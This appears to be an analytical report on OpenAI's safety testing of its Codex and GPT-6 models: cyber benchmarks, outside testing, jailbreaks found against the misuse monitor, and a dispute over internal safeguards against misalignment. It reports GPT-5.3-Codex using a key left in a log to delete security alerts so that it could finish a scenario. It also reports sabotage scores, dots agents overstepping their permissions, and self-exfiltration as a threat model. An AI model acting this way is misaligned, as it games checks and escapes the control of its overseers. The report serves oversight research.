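According to the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), OpenAI built the first of the three on an updated version of its general reasoning model. It was also OpenAI's first model trained to use compaction. A model can only work with a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. With compaction, the model condenses its record of the work when the window fills up, then continues, so a single task can run to millions of tokens.

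This helps as much with hacking as with large software projects. An attacker has to try many routes, and the commands produce long logs that soon fill the context window. OpenAI named the ability to handle long tasks as one of the main causes of the model's much better hacking results. In training a model to write software, OpenAI had fixed one of the general weaknesses that held gpt-oss back in Wallace and colleagues' hacking study.

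OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5.2-Codex as a version of GPT-5.2 optimised for coding in Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex has no clear parent model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as combining the coding ability of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2, so it has to be compared with its predecessors instead.

| | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
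|---|---|---|---|
| Professional CTF challenges | strong, but below OpenAI's threshold | best result so far | same as GPT-5.2-Codex |
| CVE-Bench (web applications) | well above earlier models, below threshold | 87%, below threshold | 90%, above threshold |
| Cyber Range (15 simulated networks) | 9 solved | 8 solved; GPT-5.2 solved 7 of the 11 it tried | 12 solved |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge (experts' consensus 80%) | 77% | 4 points below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | similar to GPT-5.2-Codex |
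| Self-improvement | five tests, modest gains on all | four tests, about level with GPT-5.2 | two tests, level with GPT-5.2-Codex or slightly lower |
| Carried over | High treatment and safeguards in biology | the same | the same, plus jailbreak tests done on earlier models |
| Verdict in biology | treated as High | treated as High | treated as High |
| Verdict in cybersecurity | below High | below High | treated as High |
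| Verdict in self-improvement | below High | below High | below High |

In biology, OpenAI continued the High treatment it had given GPT-5 but still ran the tests. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max refused every long-form question about biological weapons, so the test couldn't measure what the model knew, and OpenAI left it out of the next two cards. For the other tests, OpenAI disclosed that it counts refusals as correct answers when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. This gives the highest score the model could have reached, without the need for a separate helpful-only version. By this count, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored above the experts' consensus on tacit knowledge.

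OpenAI's self-improvement testing shrank as its cybersecurity testing expanded. METR had spent two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and estimated that it could complete software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 42 minutes about half the time, up from 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5. OpenAI reported no such outside test for GPT-5.2-Codex or GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.2-Codex set a company record on PaperBench, which tests whether a model can replicate AI research, but OpenAI didn't report a PaperBench score for GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex was probably below High in self-improvement, since it did no better than its predecessor on the two remaining tests. But these are coding models, and coding practice bears more directly on self-improvement than on any other category.

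### Three tests for three skills

OpenAI looked at past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced flaws that matter in practice, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. From GPT-5.1-Codex-Max onwards, it used one test for each skill.

The CTF challenges test the first skill. OpenAI now reports only the professional set, in which each solution must chain at least two steps that a textbook example wouldn't include.

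CVE-Bench measures consistency, meaning how often the model finds flaws at the first attempt. This matters because an attacker who keeps failing is easier to notice. The benchmark contains 40 real flaws in web applications such as online shops and content-management systems, and OpenAI could run 34 of them. OpenAI's security experts consider these flaws fairly straightforward. The model is given a general goal but no description of the flaw and no source code, so it has to probe the application from outside.

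Cyber Range tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack. It grew out of the two simulated networks that o3 and ChatGPT agent had failed to solve, and by February 2026 it had 15 scenarios. In one, the model has to notice that a server is running a modified program, find a copy of it, work out how it operates, and use a flaw in it to take over the server. In November 2025, OpenAI gave results for four of the older scenarios, filling in some of the detail missing from the GPT-5-Codex addendum. GPT-5 solved none of the four, GPT-5-Codex solved two, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved all four, including the online retailer's network.

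A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. This rule is generous, since even a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 56% chance of passing. Passing therefore shows that a model can carry out an attack, but is little evidence that it can do so reliably. Luck could also explain why GPT-5.2-Codex failed two scenarios that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had solved.

OpenAI keeps adding scenarios, so the percentages in different system cards aren't comparable. The same GPT-5.1-Codex-Max model scored 82% in December and 60% in February because the new scenarios were harder. OpenAI properly accounted for this by reporting results for all three Codex models on the same 15 scenarios.

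OpenAI was also careful about accidental shortcuts. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alarms, then found a key that OpenAI had unintentionally left in a log file, used it to delete the alerts, and finished the task. With the key removed, the model kept trying similar tricks and failed. If nobody had read the attempts, the score would have been 13 out of 15.

OpenAI lists serious limits to all three tests. CTF challenges have planned solutions. CVE-Bench covers only flaws in web applications, which matter less to a major attack than flaws in operating systems. The simulated networks have no security staff watching for intruders and are tidier than real ones. OpenAI concludes that excelling at all three is "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating.

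### What the outside testers found

Irregular, the security firm formerly called Pattern Labs, tested all three models on its own challenges. Its first result, that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was similar to GPT-5 or slightly worse, contradicted OpenAI's. The new model solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the six hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 medium challenges and one hard one.

The explanation is probably compaction. Irregular had software that supported it but not enough time to experiment, whereas OpenAI let the model use up to ten context windows. So the outside test largely left out the ability that the new training had added. SAG seems to have noticed, because it recommended making sure that outside testers draw out a model's full abilities. It also asked for harder cybersecurity tests and faster work on safeguards.

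Irregular used compaction for GPT-5.2-Codex a month later, and the results were much higher:

- 80% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 41% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max
- 79% on simulated network attacks, up from 37%
- 49% on evading detection, up from 43%

The rise is striking because Irregular skipped the easy challenges this time. Part of it must come from the better set-up, but the figures don't show how much. Attacks could also be cheap. OpenAI gives an average cost of $5.90 in computing fees for each successful run on the vulnerability challenges and $32.80 for each successful network attack.

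Irregular found no clear jump in performance for GPT-5.3-Codex, the model that OpenAI would treat as High. The model scored 86% on network attacks, 72% on vulnerabilities and 53% on evasion, while GPT-5.2, the general model, scored 100%, 80% and 53%. Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex and GPT-5.2 in its own agent software, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Neither GPT-5.2-Codex nor GPT-5.3-Codex solved anything in CyScenarioBench, a harder Irregular test in which a model must plan and carry out a long attack and recover when something goes wrong.

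GPT-6 Astra soon did much better on that test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios.

### Why OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High

OpenAI had set a minimum score on each of its three tests, which it calls "canary thresholds". GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all of them. Passing all three is necessary for High but not sufficient. OpenAI wrote that it couldn't be certain the model had High capabilities but couldn't rule them out either, so it applied the safeguards.

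As it had for ChatGPT agent in July 2025, OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" and called its decision on GPT-5.3-Codex precautionary. But for ChatGPT agent, it argued from a series of small gains and never said whether any score had passed a threshold. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it gave a rule that outsiders can follow but not fully check, because it still didn't publish the minimum scores.

In December, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of the CVE-Bench threshold. In February, it reported that model's score as 87% and the new model's as 90%. If the 87% is the December result, the threshold lies between those two scores.

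GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded only about three more times than GPT-5.2-Codex, with each model making 102 attempts (three at each of 34 challenges). If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 percentage points, which is larger than the difference. The two models scored the same on the CTF challenges, so GPT-5.2-Codex had presumably already passed that threshold.

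Cyber Range provides stronger evidence of a real advance, as the number of solved scenarios rose from 8 to 12. OpenAI had good reason to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High, but weaker grounds for confidence that GPT-5.2-Codex wasn't. SAG and OpenAI's leadership judged that the December model made mistakes too often for large-scale attacks. That is a fair reading of its scores, but a precautionary rule with any allowance for measurement error would probably have covered it too.

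### Safeguards against misuse

The High classification required OpenAI to protect against misuse before the release, and it copied the general design of ChatGPT agent's safeguards. It trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse harmful actions such as stealing credentials, and a two-stage monitor checks requests and responses. Preventing misuse is harder in cybersecurity than in biology because defenders also need to find and exploit flaws. OpenAI therefore gave logged-in users access by default and asked people who often do high-risk work to verify their identity through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

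On deliberately hard cases, the reasoning monitor caught 88.8% of the dangerous responses, but only 24.1% of the responses it flagged were dangerous. OpenAI acknowledges that so many false alarms could make it slower to find malicious users.

OpenAI also released the model with known ways around the monitor. Its testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six that worked on all the sample requests. AISI built another in about ten hours. It needed only one message and, given 200 tries, got past the safeguards on 77.8% of the requests in a set OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had fixed all seven universal attacks that AISI found on ChatGPT agent. This time it decided that its own testers' jailbreaks weren't a reason to delay the release. It promised to fix them later and relied on account bans and other safeguards in the meantime.

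OpenAI ran its two testing campaigns on models older than GPT-5.3-Codex, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December and ending with GPT-5.2-Codex in January, with the monitor attached. It thought the newer model was unlikely to change the results much. That is reasonable for the monitor, which is separate software, but OpenAI still carried over part of its evidence about safeguards while repeating the capability tests.

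### The dispute over safeguards inside OpenAI

For models with High cybersecurity capability, the framework also requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning harmful action by the model itself, during large-scale use inside OpenAI. A misaligned model that is good at breaking into computers could copy itself out of OpenAI's systems or sabotage research.

OpenAI hadn't finished those safeguards when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It had been monitoring internal use for five months, but only after the fact, and conceded that this wouldn't be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal risks. In a note in the system card, OpenAI argued that it didn't need one. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the intent was to require these safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended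 periods. OpenAI had no evidence that the model had that ability.

Days later the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53. The law, in force since January 2026, requires large AI companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a violation could cost the company millions of dollars. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was confident it had complied, and that proxy tests and expert judgment, including SAG's, had found no long-range autonomy.

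Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said of the rule, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. It also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy when an earlier, less advanced model already led the rankings for completing tasks alone. The California attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny whether it was investigating.

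Calvin's reading of the text is more convincing, because the framework already has a separate provision on misalignment safeguards for autonomous models rated High in some category. If the cybersecurity rule also applied only to autonomous models, it would add very little.

OpenAI's factual claim is harder to judge because the company admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy. Some evidence supports the claim: GPT-5.3-Codex solved nothing in CyScenarioBench, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that it seldom acted covertly. Other evidence in the same card counts against it. OpenAI wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours. Apollo also scored the model's ability to sabotage AI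 research when told to at 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and warned that such gains weaken any safety argument that relies on what a model cannot do.

OpenAI took a precautionary approach to hacking and acted as though the model had the capability if it couldn't rule that out. But for autonomy, it took the lack of good evidence as a reason not to act.

In July 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model had breached Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented these safeguards. OpenAI accepted the requirement for Astra. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), staff can stop a task when the internal monitor alerts them, and a model must pass alignment tests before employees can use it. OpenAI still justifies these safeguards by both Astra's cybersecurity capability and its ability to act autonomously,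 so it hasn't given up its reading of the rule.

### Newer products: dots, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Cyber

After February 2026, OpenAI extended the safeguards from its coding model to its general-purpose models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published a month after GPT-5.3-Codex, describes the first general-purpose model with protections for High cybersecurity capability. These protections build on those for Codex. For later products, OpenAI has sometimes relied on a base model's test results and sometimes published new ones.

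Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, run on Astra rather than a new model. Each has a cloud computer and a browser, and can hand work to other agents. OpenAI ran no new biology or hacking tests for dots and instead applied Astra's classifications, High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity. Skipping the cybersecurity tests matters little because Critical is the top level. Skipping the biology tests is harder to justify, since a higher level exists and an agent with more time might do better. The appendix on dots has no entry for self-improvement.

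OpenAI did test what was new about dots, their ability to work by themselves for long periods. It sent them 16,600 malicious emails among ordinary ones, and none of the attacks succeeded. It also checked that the misuse monitor blocked about as many dangerous requests as it did in Codex. The most informative test gave an agent a chain of related tasks in which its permissions changed along the way, often without anyone saying so. When there were five tasks between the first and the last, OpenAI flagged 8.6% of the runs for moderate overstepping, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. When there were ten, it flagged 19.7%, an increase that a test of Astra on single tasks would not have shown.

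OpenAI ran the four biology tests for High on GPT-6 Luna, a less capable relative of Astra released the same month, but not the four for Critical. Its stated reason was that Luna had scored below an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every High test. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself below Critical on all four Critical tests. This reasoning works if the two groups of tests rank models in roughly the same order. The rankings may differ slightly, because GPT-6 Sol did slightly better than the stronger Astra on two of the Critical tests. But none of the models came close enough to the thresholds for such small reversals to matter, so the decision looks sound.

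OpenAI also published its thresholds for High in biology alongside these results, the kind of figure that METR had asked for a year earlier:

| Biology test | High threshold | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| Errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | 44.4% | 34.9% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished protocols) | 36.4% | 45.3% | 38.6% |

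Both models pass two of the four, and OpenAI treats both as High.

GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November 2026, is the most direct test of the practice so far, because its training was aimed at a Tracked Category. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a version of Astra trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within limits set by researchers. OpenAI gave the model its own system card, while the company's *Deployment safety* page lists only addenda for two other recent models, GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6.1 Terra. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that only a small number of approved customers could use GPT-6 Cyber at first.

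OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical, the same rating as its parent model. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) gives some of the company's results. The model wrote working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same software. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a flaw it has been told about, it scored 48.5%, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber.

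These comparisons are with the previous generation, so they combine the gain from Astra with the gain from the specialist training. The gain from the specialist training may be small. In that generation, GPT-5.6 Sol's best score on ExploitGym was 30.3%, less than two points below GPT-5.6 Cyber's, though OpenAI may have tested the two under different conditions.
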